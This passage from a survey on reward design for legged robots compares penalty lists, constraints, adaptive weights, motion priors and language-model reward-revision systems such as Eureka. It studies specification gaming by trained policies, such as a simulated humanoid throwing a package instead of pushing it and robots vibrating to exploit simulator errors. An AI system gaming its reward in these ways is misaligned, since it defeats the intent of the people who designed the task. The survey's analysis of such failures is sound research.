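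| Vertical speed | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Roll and pitch speed | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Joint acceleration | 0.00000025 | 0.00000025 | 0.00000025 | 0.000005 |
| Change of action | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.0 |
| Body height error | 10 | 30 | 1 | 30 |

The three groups almost certainly inherited the value 0.00000025, since they are very unlikely to have arrived at it independently. *SayTap* (2023), which has the same weights for vertical speed and for roll and pitch speed, states that its reward is based on legged gym, a training library.

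An inherited weight can still have a different effect. In the two rewards that give 2.0 for matching the speed, the vertical-speed penalty counts half as much relative to the task as it does in the other two. *Shape Your Body* also averages its joint and action penalties over the joints, so those weights aren't directly comparable with the others.

### Adapting a list to one robot

More of the reasons are documented for Asimov, an open-source humanoid built by Menlo. The company's *Teaching a humanoid to walk* (2026) describes a reward based on published ones from Unitree, Booster Robotics and the MJLab library. Asimov's feet are only about 21 centimetres apart, which makes sideways balance harder, so Menlo raised the penalty on pelvis rotation from 0.05 to 0.08 and penalized angular momentum. The ankles can't bend far, so the reward holds them closer to their default pose than the hips and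 knees.

Menlo also penalizes hard footfalls to prevent stomping and rewards air time to prevent shuffling, but it doesn't say that Asimov ever stomped or shuffled. The one early fault it reports is violent oscillation when the robot started up, which the team investigated by looking at the data the policy received.

Menlo's undated chapter *Reward Design* lists 13 reward terms and states that reward changes alone did not make the policy work on hardware. That required more accurate models of the motors, the timing and the sensor data. On the real robot, measurements from the hips arrive 6 to 9 milliseconds late because the computer reads the motors one after another, so the team reproduced these delays in simulation.

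Menlo's *How we achieved zero-shot sim2real for Asimov* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the same policy worked on several units, without tuning for each one, on flat ground and gentle slopes. Training now also rewarded movement in the style of recorded motions, and Menlo credited the improvement mostly to more predictable hardware. The improvement is therefore poor evidence for or against the original list of penalties.

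*Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025) also adapts its list of reward terms to the robot's body. It uses 14 terms for the four-legged ANYmal-D and 16 for the humanoid GR-1, including one that keeps the humanoid's arms near their default position. The quadruped has no arms, so this term covers a new part of the body and doesn't necessarily mean that an earlier penalty had failed.

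Sometimes a designer has to remove a standard penalty. *SayTap* penalizes vertical speed, roll and pitch in most gaits, including the trot, but switches these penalties off for bounding, in which a quadruped's body has to rock and rise.

### How short a list can be

Seo and colleagues used a short reward function for their two humanoids. It rewards following the commanded speed and turn, lifting the feet to a suitable height and staying upright, and it penalizes a tilted torso, extreme joint positions, badly placed feet and abrupt actions. The researchers say they do not aim to enforce a particular style.

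The list is so short partly because other parts of training serve a similar purpose, and a count of reward terms leaves them out. A run ends if anything except a foot touches the ground, so the designers don't need a separate penalty for scraping a shin. They add mirrored copies of the robot's experience to encourage a symmetrical walk. They also limit the joint targets to the range that each joint can reach, and increase the penalties gradually as the robot learns to stay up.

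*OmniRetarget* (2025) uses only five reward terms to train a humanoid to carry objects and move through scenes by following human motions. It explains that earlier projects added many terms, such as ones for foot contact time, to compensate for errors in their motion data. With cleaner data, those terms were unnecessary. Some patches in older reward functions may therefore have been compensating for faulty reference motions.

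A reward tuned for one optimizer may need new penalties with another. In *FastTD3* (2025), an earlier project from Seo's group, a reward that others had tuned for the common algorithm PPO produced a natural walk with PPO but abrupt arm movements with FastTD3. Stronger penalties fixed the FastTD3 gait but made the PPO gait too slow. Seven months later, the group's short list of reward terms worked nearly unchanged with both algorithms, although robots trained with PPO still had trouble with strong pushes. This suggests that a reward doesn't always need separate patches for each optimizer.

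### Few known faults, or endless repairs?

The shared penalty lists could mean that legged robots have only a few common faults and that designers now know most of them. Different groups repeatedly report small steps, dragging feet, hard landings and scraped legs. *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* penalizes contact at the thighs and calves because they would otherwise graze the edges of stairs, and another group added the same kind of penalty in 2026 after seeing its quadruped scrape its calves. If every penalty mainly led to a new fault, one list would be unlikely to work for dozens of robots.

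But the lists are long, and designers keep adjusting them. Morgenstein uses the same terms on every robot but says that getting the weights right on each one takes practice. The body-height penalty in the table varies from 1 to 30. GR-1 and Asimov both needed extra terms. Someone who expects endless patching could see these adjustments as further patches.

Copying makes the shared lists weaker evidence than they seem. If three papers inherit a penalty from the same library, they don't show that three groups found the fault independently. Groups that start with the full list may also never find out which faults their robots would have had without it.

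Tuning is weak evidence for the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem, however. Raising the weight on pelvis rotation addresses a fault designers already knew about, on a robot more prone to it, so it isn't displacement. Apart from Morgenstein's conjecture about falling, the walking records here contain little displacement. Rudin's stalling robot comes closest, and one more penalty fixed the stalling.

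On balance, the first reading fits ordinary walking better. Designers have worked on much the same task for years, and most of the faults they describe are familiar. There is less evidence for this reading in jumping, climbing and unusual bodies, where standard reward terms can hinder the robot.

### What a printed list leaves out

A table of reward terms doesn't show when the designers added each one, and even an ordered list may follow a recipe rather than the project's history. Menlo's *Tutorial 6* recommends starting with the task, then adding terms for gait and foot contact in response to what the robot does, and finally tuning for smoothness and safety. Digit's designers worked in roughly this order, but another group could copy every term at once and list them the same way.

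Two-stage training sometimes reveals part of the order in which penalties were added. The ANYmal-D and GR-1 controllers were first trained to a baseline, then trained with a penalty on joint motion during standing, to make the robots stand better on hardware. The description omits what the robots had been doing wrong.

The final table also omits patches that failed. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) collects entries to a simulated walking competition. One team's agent walked with its legs passing through each other because the simulator didn't check for collisions between them. The team penalized the hip angle that brought a thigh across the center line, but the legs still crossed. A penalty on straight knees had no noticeable effect. We know about these attempts only because the team included a section on unsuccessful experiments.

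Other terms stay in the reward function but have little effect in the reported tests. *PGTT* (2025) added a foot-contact penalty mainly for rare cases, such as a foot brushing the edge of a step. Removing it lowered success on 7-centimetre stairs from 83.4% to 82.6%, while removing a reward for foot timing lowered it to 75.5%. In *Acrobotics* (2025), removing a penalty on changes in torque had a negligible effect, perhaps because its weight was a millionth of another penalty's.

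A reward term may also serve a purpose other than shaping the final gait. The robot in *Gait in Eight* (2025) learned directly on hardware, where every fall risks damage. Adding penalties to the tracking terms halved falls during training at the same target speed. In the arrival task, ANYmal received a temporary reward for heading toward the target, which switched off once the task reward reached half its maximum. This term helped the robot start learning and had no direct effect on the final policy.

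The number of penalties in a reward function depends on how the designers write the formula. Nearly all the terms in Digit's reward function range from zero to a fixed maximum, so its torque term shrinks as the robot uses more torque but never goes below zero. *Shape Your Body* subtracts reward for torque instead. Both terms discourage high torque, but a count of penalties would include only the second.

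## Choosing what to add: a penalty, a positive reward, a constraint or a reference motion

A penalty is one way to deal with a robot that scrapes its shins or slides its feet. The designer can instead reward the movement they want, set a limit on the fault, keep the new policy close to an old one, or train the robot to move like a recorded animal. The choice affects how many rounds of repair the designer needs and which faults can still occur.

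### One robot repaired twice

In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) corrected the same simulated robot's behaviour once with penalties and once with constraints, and logged every round. The original reward had one term for moving forward faster than 1 metre per second and another for using little torque. The robot trained on it often scraped its shanks or bumped into itself. It also slid its feet and didn't trot.

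| Round | Change | Speed reward | Body contact | Foot slip (m/s) | Gait error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| Penalty 1 | Contact weight 1 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Penalty 2 | Contact weight 100 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 2.10 | 0.50 |
| Penalty 3 | Contact weight 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.23 | 0.49 |
| Penalty 4 | Slip weight 1 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.28 | 0.50 |
| Penalty 5 | Slip weight 100 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
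| Penalty 6 | Slip weight 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Penalty 7 | Slip weight 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Penalty 8 | Gait weight 100 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Penalty 9 | Gait weight 10,000 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Constraint 1 | Contact at most 0.025 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.44 | 0.51 |
| Constraint 2 | Slip at most 0.1 m/s | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Constraint 3 | Gait error at most 0.025 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.024 |

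All three faults were present at the start, and neither method produced a new one. The penalties took nine rounds and the constraints three, but the six extra rounds were all spent finding weights. A designer who had guessed 10,000, 1,000 and 10,000 at first would also have needed only three rounds. The designers were also a little stricter with the penalties. In the second round they rejected a contact rate of 0.02 as still too frequent, although it would have met the 0.025 limit they set in the constrained version.

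Foot slip is the closest thing to displacement in the log. It rose from 1.10 to 1.23 metres per second when a penalty stopped the body contact, and to 1.44 under the constraint. A robot that can no longer push off with its shanks may push harder with sliding feet. But Kim and colleagues don't discuss the rise, and they log only one result for each setting, so it could also be due to a different random seed.

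In the later rounds with penalties, the work on the gait raised foot slip from 0.09 to 0.12 and lowered the speed reward. With constraints, slip rose from 0.05 to 0.09 but stayed below its limit. A penalty on slipping is weighed against everything else in the sum, so each new term can weaken an earlier fix. Adding terms doesn't weaken a limit in this way, provided some policy can satisfy all the limits at once.

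### How a constraint works

Kim and colleagues use two types of constraint. A probabilistic constraint caps how often an event happens, such as body contact in at most 2.5% of time steps. An average constraint caps the mean of a physical quantity, such as the speed of the feet while they touch the ground. The optimizer then maximizes

$$J(\pi)+\frac{1}{t}\sum_k \log\bigl(d_k-C_k(\pi)\bigr),$$

where *J* is the expected total reward of policy π, *C_k* its expected total cost on constraint *k*, *d_k* the limit on that cost, and *t* a fixed number that sets how sharply the effect rises near the limit. The logarithm falls toward minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit. Differentiating shows that the pressure against the cost is 1/(*t*(*d_k* − *C_k*)), so it doubles whenever the remaining margin halves. Far from the limit it is close to zero. The constraint is in effect a penalty whose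 weight adjusts itself.

An untrained policy breaks most of the limits, which would make the logarithm undefined. So at each update, the method moves any broken limit to just above the policy's current cost, then tightens it as the policy improves.

How a cost is penalized near its limit affects where the policy settles. Kim and colleagues compared their logarithmic method with one that penalizes a cost only while it exceeds the limit. Policies trained with the second method tended to settle right at the limit and sometimes crossed it. For example, the robots' feet slid at 0.2 metres per second, exactly the maximum allowed, compared with 0.15 under the logarithmic method. Settling at the limit is literally a nearest unblocked strategy, but it is harmless if the designer is content with any value up to the limit.

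A limit also permits any behavior that stays within it. The robots received 100 commands a second, so a 2.5% cap on body contact would allow it in two or three time steps every second, though in practice the trained robots had body contact in less than 1% of time steps. A limit on an average would allow one violent slip among many clean steps.

Kim and colleagues used 3 reward terms and 11 constraints to train six four-legged robots and the humanoid Atlas, with masses from 11 to 135 kilograms. They retuned only one reward weight between robots, the one on torque, and set it 30 times as high for the small quadruped Mini-cheetah as for Atlas. An automatic adjustment for mass then widened that gap. Two of the quadrupeds later walked outdoors on stairs, slopes and loose planks.

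Kim and colleagues also transferred a conventional reward with 12 terms, carefully tuned for a quadruped called Raibo, to ANYmal C, which weighs twice as much. ANYmal C followed commands poorly and held its joints far from their normal pose, because the term that had kept Raibo's joints in place was too weak on the larger robot. The constrained version transferred without these problems. On Raibo, however, the controller trained with the conventional reward followed speed commands more accurately than the constrained one until Kim and colleagues changed the formula for the constrained version's tracking term.

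The designers still had to choose limits, some of them by judgment. They took joint speed and torque limits automatically from the robots' description files. They set the limits on foot slip and stray body motion after looking at training logs, scaled the foot heights to each body, and allowed Atlas more slip because its simulated feet are boxes rather than spheres. To stop Atlas from walking with its legs too far apart, they chose its hip range by watching online videos of the robot. Choosing that range in degrees took the same judgment as adding a penalty for a wide stance.

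### Weights that change while the robot learns

Kim and colleagues' limits apply to the finished policy, and a simulated robot can break them freely on the way. A robot that learns on real ground can't. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, propose a method called ROGER that shifts weight from the task to the penalties whenever the robot gets near a limit. The reward is

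$$r=\lambda_0R_0-\sum_i\lambda_iR_i,\qquad \lambda_0=1-\Delta,\qquad \Delta=\min\Bigl\{1,\ \sum_j (\tilde R_j/\tau_j)^2\Bigr\},$$

where *R₀* is the task reward, *R_i* a penalty such as body tilt, *τ_i* its limit, and *R̃_i* an estimate of the penalty that allows for the spread in recent trials. The penalties share the weight Δ in proportion to their squared ratios. If a robot rolls to half its permitted angle and doesn't pitch at all, Δ is 0.25, so forward speed keeps a weight of 0.75. At the full angle, speed counts for nothing and the optimizer works only on reducing the roll.

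A simulated 60-kilogram quadruped trained with ROGER reached 0.6 metres per second and broke its roll and pitch limits of about 10 degrees once in 50,000 time steps. A well-tuned fixed penalty also kept the robot almost entirely within the limits, but at only about 0.3 metres per second. The paper gives the difference as 50%, though these rounded speeds imply a doubling. With no penalties, the robot was as fast as with ROGER but tilted by more than 30 degrees.

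The physical robot then learned to walk from scratch in under an hour while dragging a 15-kilogram safety frame attached by slack ropes. It didn't fall in any of five trials. On flat ground it learned short steps with little foot lift, which Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong attribute to needing to stay stable during random exploration. A designer who wanted a longer stride would have to specify it separately. On a field of uneven steps the robot failed at first, and it got across only after they started it from a stepping gait that lifted its feet higher.

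ROGER chooses the weights well, but it does nothing about a fault that the reward doesn't measure. With limits on both torque and tilt, a simulated one-legged hopper used 57% less torque and tilted 59% less than under the standard reward. When either limit was removed, the quantity it had limited returned to its usual level. ROGER's safety guarantees also don't cover every machine. They assume gentler dynamics than the hopper's, and Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong could not rule out that the hopper would fall.

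### Rewarding the intended posture

A positive term, such as Digit's reward for single-foot contact, is usually broader than a penalty on one fault, so it can also exclude movements that the robot needs.

Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a simulated humanoid to run. With a basic reward, it ran with its legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns. After they added positive terms for an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres, and straight, symmetrical legs, the legs straightened.

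They then multiplied each term's weight by factors from 0.1 to 10. At high weights, the robot satisfied the description but ran worse. The upright-torso term impaired running the most, since a runner's torso naturally sways and leans into turns.

Rescaling the same three terms did much less harm when they were in potential-based form, in which the robot earns reward for getting closer to the described posture rather than for being in it. The variance in final reward across ten training runs was also about half as large. But the potential-based terms enforced the posture less strongly. The robot ran at an average height of 0.639 metres with them and 0.596 metres with ordinary terms.

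In theory, potential-based terms can't change which policy is best, but Jeon and colleagues gave up part of that guarantee. Training was unstable with the usual discount factor inside the terms, so they set it to 1 there, while the optimizer went on discounting by 0.99. The altered term splits into two parts:

$$\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)=\bigl[0.99\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\bigr]+0.01\,\Phi(s').$$

The bracketed expression is a true potential-based term. The remainder is an ordinary posture reward at a hundredth of the strength, so it stays weak even when its weight is increased tenfold. This probably explains some of the tolerance to rescaling.

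Adding a term that barely changes the ranking of policies straightened the robot's legs, so the inward-turned gait was probably a local optimum. This fits Jeon and colleagues' view that the stance helped the robot avoid falling early in training and then persisted even though it was a handicap later.

### Charging for energy

An energy penalty discourages flailing, stamping and vibrating all at once. As in the four-behavior model, its weight is hard to choose. Mahankali, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy* that a robot can do well on the combined reward by using very little energy and ignoring the task.

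Their solution, EIPO, looks for the policy that uses the least energy among those that earn the most task reward. It trains two policies side by side, one on task reward alone and one on both task reward and energy use. Whenever the second policy falls behind the first on the task, EIPO gives task reward more weight.

One experiment compared EIPO with ordinary training at nine fixed energy weights, using three seeds each. On flat ground, EIPO earned more task reward than any of the nine, though it used slightly more energy than the best-tuned one. On rough ground, ordinary training did badly with no energy penalty, so penalizing energy use helped the robot do its task. Without the penalty, training had presumably got stuck in a local optimum.

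Because EIPO puts the task strictly first, it can't correct a bad gait that earns more task reward than a good one. In the hopping example, hopping earned 12 points on the original reward and walking earned 10. EIPO would produce hopping, because energy would only break ties between behaviors that do equally well on the task. Mahankali and colleagues' flat-ground reward made such ties common, since any forward speed at or above the command earned the full amount. The method therefore works best when good and bad gaits earn the same task reward.

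The reward also needed more than its two main terms. Mahankali and colleagues added a constant bonus for staying up, so that the robot wouldn't fall early to save energy. In some tasks they also ended a run if any part of the robot except a foot touched something, and in one task they ended it if power exceeded 800 watts.

### Holding a new gait close to the old one

In *Iterative Reinforcement Learning Based Design of Dynamic Locomotion Skills for Cassie* (2019), Xie, Clary and colleagues complain that designers repair a policy by adjusting and adding reward terms, which produces "ever-more cumbersome reward functions" and can change the robot's behavior in unexpected ways. Their method discards the old reward at each round and keeps samples of the old behavior instead.

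The designer first runs the old policy and records what it does in many different states. The new policy then maximizes

$$J_{\text{reward}}-w\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\bigl[(m_{\text{new}}(s)-m_{\text{old}}(s))^2\bigr],$$

where *m*(*s*) is the action a policy would take in the recorded state *s*, without exploration noise, and *w* sets how strongly the old actions hold the new policy back. The new reward can therefore be very short, because the samples preserve everything it doesn't mention.

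During recording, Xie and colleagues disturb the old policy with random noise, so that the samples include recoveries from a stumble as well as undisturbed steps. A small network trained on only 600 noisy samples scored about 394 in simulation, as high as the original policy, while a similar network trained on undisturbed steps scored 66. On the physical robot, 5,000 to 10,000 samples were enough to reproduce walking at various speeds.

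Cassie is a two-legged robot about a metre tall. Its first policies imitated reference motions, mostly from an existing controller, and shook the pelvis in a way that would wear out the hardware. Xie and colleagues wrote a new reward, half for keeping the pelvis steady and half for matching the commanded speed. When they continued training the stepping policy on this reward alone, with a commanded speed of zero, Cassie learned to stand still, because that kept the pelvis steady and the reward had no term for stepping. When they added 3,000 recorded samples to the objective, Cassie kept stepping and the shaking subsided.

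The movement was still noisy, so Xie and colleagues next rewarded only low joint acceleration. On its own, this reward too would favor standing still, but the samples preserved the walk, and the robot's feet landed more softly and quietly. In a separate redesign, a penalty for lifting the feet less than 20 centimetres doubled the height of the steps, and Cassie could then recover after stepping on boards in its path. The researchers report no new fault after any of these changes, though the physical robot took uneven steps for reasons they hadn't found.

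The method is in a sense a deliberate search for a nearest unblocked strategy, since it finds a behavior close to the old one that satisfies the new reward. A designer wants this when the old gait was good apart from one flaw. If the gait was bad from the start, the samples also preserve the bad parts, and a repair has to overcome them. Hopping, for example, could be hard to turn into walking this way.

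### Movement borrowed from a dog

Instead of describing good movement, a designer can supply examples of it. Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, used 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd. They trained a second network, the discriminator, to output 1 for the dog's movements and −1 for the robot's. With *D* as its output, the robot earns a style reward of

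$$\max\bigl[0,\ 1-0.25\,(D-1)^2\bigr],$$

which is 1 for movement that the discriminator takes for the dog's and 0 for movement that it firmly assigns to the robot. As the robot improves, the discriminator continues to train on the remaining differences. The style reward had a weight of 0.65 and the reward for following speed commands 0.35.

They compared this with training on 13 hand-written style terms from Rudin and colleagues, most of which penalize known faults, and with training without a style reward. Cost of transport is the mechanical power a robot uses, divided by its weight times its speed.

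| Style reward | Speed when told 1.6 m/s | Cost of transport at 0.4 m/s | Cost of transport at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's movement | 1.52 | 1.07 | 1.12 |
| 13 hand-written terms | 1.67 | 1.54 | 1.41 |
| None | 1.61 | 14.03 | 5.18 |

The robot with no style reward followed the commands very accurately by vibrating its legs violently against the ground, which exploited errors in the simulator. Rewarding the robot for moving like a dog prevented this without any reward term about vibration. The physical robot also changed its gait with its speed, as animals do, from a pace at 1 metre per second to a canter at 2 metres per second.

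A discriminator can penalize only differences that appear in its inputs. Escontrela and colleagues gave their discriminator positions and velocities but no forces, so a robot could land harder than a dog without penalty as long as its movements resembled the dog's. *ADP* (2026) makes the related criticism that recovering from a push takes suitable momentum and ground contact as well as the right style of movement, and it proposes comparing dynamics instead.

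Recent humanoid projects still use the method, but their designers have many choices to make. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) selects 127 walking clips from a larger collection, leaving out other kinds of movement, and gives style a weight of only 0.1. *DAMP* (2026) shifts the balance between task and style during training. *Booster Lab* (2026) builds a process for curating human demonstrations and simulated robot movements before training begins.

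If a fault appears anyway, the designer has no obvious term to adjust. *HuMBLE* (2026) notes that training against a discriminator can be sensitive to reward scale and discriminator design, and that the style reward gives only indirect control over the result. A designer who dislikes how the robot swings one arm may have to find different reference clips or add a penalty.

### Where the saved rounds come from

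Constraints and adaptive weights save rounds of tuning but don't reduce the number of faults somebody has to notice, since a designer must still decide to measure foot slip before limiting it. Choosing a limit also takes work, but more of that work carries over to the next robot. Kim and colleagues used the same slip limit for all six quadrupeds, while the weights tuned for Raibo failed on the second robot they tried.

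The strongest evidence for reducing the number of faults a designer must find one by one is for motion data, because one short recording did the job of 13 terms. The evidence for an energy penalty is weaker. But using a recording shifts much of the work to choosing and cleaning clips, and nobody has measured whether that takes less time than writing penalties. It also requires an animal or person whose body is enough like the robot's. The Cassie method reduces the rounds spent undoing a repair's side effects, but only when the designer already has a decent gait for the robot.

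Among these projects, only Kim and colleagues counted rounds. Their task was simple, and the designers were the inventors of the constrained method. Their log supports replacing a penalty with a limit when the designer can say how much of something is acceptable. A penalty still makes sense when less is always better, and Kim and colleagues kept penalties on torque and jerky commands in the reward.

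## Language models that write and revise the reward

Kim and colleagues needed nine rounds of penalties to fix one robot's behavior, and in each round a person studied the behavior and edited the reward. A large language model can now do both tasks. It can also try many versions of a patch at once, which speeds up the search but changes what a patch history looks like.

### Eureka and the automated loop

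Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, call Eureka (Ma and colleagues, 2023) the first fully automated system for refining rewards over several rounds. In Eureka, a language model receives a description of the task and the simulator's code, which lists the quantities that a reward can use. It writes several reward functions, and the optimizer trains a separate policy on each. The program then picks the policy with the best task score and sends the model that policy's reward code, its score and statistics on each reward term. The model writes a batch of revised rewards, and the cycle repeats.

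Liu and colleagues give Eureka's original settings as five rounds of 16 rewards, so one search trains 80 policies. An engineer usually tries one patch per round and has to deal with its effects. In Eureka, a patch that leads to a worse fault is normally discarded because one of the 15 others from the same round does better. The sequence of winning rewards can therefore show few setbacks even if most of the patches failed.

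In Text2Reward (2024), as Liu and colleagues describe it, people watch the trained robot and tell the language model what to change. Liu and colleagues object that this manual work limits how far the method can scale, but a person watching a robot can report a problem that no reward term measures.

DrEureka (2024), a follow-up to Eureka, adds safety instructions to the prompt. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues write in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that this makes the resulting rewards harder to hack, but they don't name a particular fault that the instructions prevented. Liu and colleagues also don't name a particular fault that human corrections removed in Text2Reward.

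### A thrown package and a pushed one

Lee and colleagues tested Eureka on a simulated humanoid that had to deliver a package. The package was a box 80 centimetres wide that weighed only about 2.6 kilograms, and its target was roughly two metres away. The instruction was to walk to the package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to the target. The simulator counted a delivery as successful if the box came within 10 centimetres of the target, however it got there.

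With Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package. It succeeded in 95% of trials.

In this comparison, Eureka's feedback consisted of the success rate and the mean, minimum and maximum of each reward term. A throw and a push both give a high success rate, so the feedback can distinguish them only if the reward already contains a term on which they differ, such as hand contact. The term statistics are therefore least useful when the designer has left something out of the reward, which is the situation the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument describes.

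Lee and colleagues' Reward Design Agent adds a visual check. OpenAI's GPT-5 first splits the instruction into subtasks (seven for the package) and writes a set of rewards. After training, it receives images from three runs of each policy, along with the values of the reward terms. It gives each subtask a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains the score. The program keeps the reward with the highest average score. GPT-5 may then reword one subtask, and it revises the reward to address the main failure. The search ends after five rounds.

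Lee and colleagues added the parts to Eureka one at a time to find out which mattered. They measured *alignment*, or how closely the robot's behavior follows the instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1. Eureka alone averaged 0.31 across the package task and a task in which an arm plugs in a charger. Continuing from the previous round's best policy, instead of training from scratch, raised alignment to 0.35. Adding the visual check raised it to 0.82, and success rose from 0.55 to 0.83. The extra training from carrying a policy over between rounds therefore explains little of the improvement.

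The comparison may still make the visual check look more effective than it is on this task. The fixed prompt for judging behavior instructs GPT-5 to look for unintended strategies and includes a worked example in which a humanoid crawls toward a package when it should walk, whereas Eureka's prompt only requests a reward that maximizes success.

### Results on 16 tasks

Lee and colleagues ran both systems with GPT-5 on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and four humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench, with three seeds per task. They also trained policies on the benchmarks' hand-written rewards and on a reward given only for success.

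| Reward | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Hand-written | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Success only | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

On the tabletop tasks, the Reward Design Agent has a higher average success rate than Eureka only because Eureka never plugged in the charger. On the other eleven tasks, Eureka's success rate averages 0.95 and the Reward Design Agent's averages 0.92. Lee and colleagues conclude that numerical feedback is enough for short tasks like these.

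On the humanoid tasks, Eureka succeeded more often but followed the instructions less closely. The hand-written rewards had low alignment partly because of how the comparison was set up. HumanoidBench supplies no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own, which the benchmark's designers could not have had in mind when they designed the rewards. Those rewards were also not revised further during the comparison.

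The alignment scores come from another language model, GPT-4.1, which rated videos of the robot from 1 to 5. Each task received 60 ratings. To reduce bias, Lee and colleagues chose a different model from the one that wrote the rewards, but they report no comparison with human ratings.

The basketball task gives some reason to doubt the alignment scores. The Reward Design Agent's policies received a perfect 1.00 there, which was supposed to mean that the robot had achieved every goal, but the benchmark recorded no successes. Without basketball, the Reward Design Agent's average alignment on the humanoid tasks falls to 0.60 and Eureka's to 0.46, which cuts the gap from 0.23 to 0.14.

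Lee and colleagues say that rewards for catching the ball consistently discouraged the robot from exploring throws. The robot seems to have been stuck in a local optimum, since it never learned how much reward a throw could bring. Five rounds of revising the reward didn't fix the problem.

Much of the system's success also depends on how many rewards it tries. On the package and charger tasks, eight rewards per round gave an alignment of 0.84 and a success rate of 1.00. With one reward per round, the closest equivalent to an engineer repeatedly patching a single reward, the figures were 0.46 and 0.20. But a full search took a lot of graphics-card time, 20 to 40 hours for a tabletop task and 240 to 360 for a humanoid one.

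### What followed the hand-contact patch

The appendix to Lee and colleagues' paper prints one cycle of revision for the package task. The humanoid hadn't thrown the box this time. It crouched, leaned its upper body against the box and pushed it forward, with weak and uneven contact from its hands. (The leaning did not replace the throwing, because the throw came from Eureka's separate search.)

GPT-5 gave the hand-contact subtask 0.5 and concluded that the rewards for moving the box had outweighed the reward for using both hands. It made hand contact count for more and multiplied the reward for forward motion by the contact score of whichever hand was doing worse:

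$$r_{\text{forward}}=\bigl(1-e^{-v}\bigr)\,\min(c_{\text{left}},c_{\text{right}}),\qquad c=\frac{e^{-5d}}{1+e^{10p}}.$$

Here *v* is the box's speed toward the target, *d* is the distance in metres from a hand to the middle of the box's rear face, and *p* is how far the hand is in front of the box's centre. If the box moves at 0.4 metres per second, the reward for forward motion is 0.08 when both hands score 0.25 and 0.33 when both score 1. The patch applied the same multiplier to the reward for getting the box closer to its target.

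This is broader than a penalty on leaning, because moving the box by any method, including a kick or a throw, now earns little unless both hands are near its rear face. But the score still measures only where the hands are, not whether they touch anything. A humanoid that pushed with its palms flat on the box, 30 centimetres apart, would score about 0.46 for each hand. One that leaned its chest on the upper edge, with its hands hanging 5 centimetres from the middle of the face, would score about 0.77. Leaning, the nearest unblocked strategy, would therefore earn more for forward motion than the intended push.

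Lee and colleagues don't report whether any policy found this strategy. They report that success on the package task reached 1.0 within the first two rounds, while the alignment score rose from 0.30 to 0.68 by the end of the search. The rise is some evidence against displacement, since an equally bad replacement should have kept the score low. But 0.68 lies between "partially correct" and "mostly correct" on GPT-4.1's scale, and they don't describe the remaining faults or how the robot moved immediately after the patch.

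The printed run contains a second fault, which GPT-5 did not mention in its revision notes. The box came to rest close to the target, and the robot stayed pressed against it until time ran out, without registering a success. The printed starting reward could encourage this. It gives a bonus of 8 points for success, which ends the episode. A motionless box 15 centimetres from the target earns about 0.23 points per step from three of the other terms. With the discount factor of 0.98 that Lee and colleagues used, a long series of such steps is worth about 11.6 points, so the robot would receive less reward for finishing than for continuing. Popov and colleagues suspected something similar when their arm held its brick instead of stacking it.

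GPT-5 detected that the box had stopped short and suggested that precise final placement was missing. A video shows where the box stopped, but the reason it stopped there may be how the reward adds up over time.

### The charger that stopped at the socket

In the other printed cycle, the arm picked up the charger, carried it to the socket and hovered there until the episode ended. GPT-5 gave full marks for grasping and lifting, 0.5 for alignment with the socket and 0 for insertion. According to its explanation, the distance reward had almost leveled off, so pushing further would have increased it only slightly.

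Its notes on the reward revision describe a different problem. According to them, the arm had turned the charger to the right angle in mid-air but had not brought it to the socket, because the distance reward *e*^(−200*d*) was almost zero beyond a few centimetres. At 3 centimetres, that formula gives 0.002, while the proposed replacement, *e*^(−20*d*), gives 0.55. But the printed starting reward already used *e*^(−20*d*). The revised code also adds a term that rises sharply over the last centimetre, which is consistent with the reported hovering.

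These pieces probably come from different candidates in the same search. The package example has a similar mismatch, because GPT-5's analysis refers to reward terms that aren't in the printed starting reward. So readers can't confirm that each patch was a response to the behavior printed above it, even though both examples look like complete patch histories.

The final policies plugged in the charger in 67% of trials, while Eureka and the hand-written reward never succeeded. Lee and colleagues don't say whether the policies still hovered at the socket in the failed trials.

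### When the diagnosis is wrong

A simpler way to decide how to revise a reward is to use a few numerical rules. Wang, Tang and colleagues studied this in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), mostly in grid worlds where an agent might have to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a reward, and the program briefly trained an agent to test it. If the agent earned a lot of reward but succeeded less than 20% of the time, the program warned the model of reward hacking. If reward and success were both very low, it warned that the reward was too weak. The model could revise its reward up to three times before full training began.

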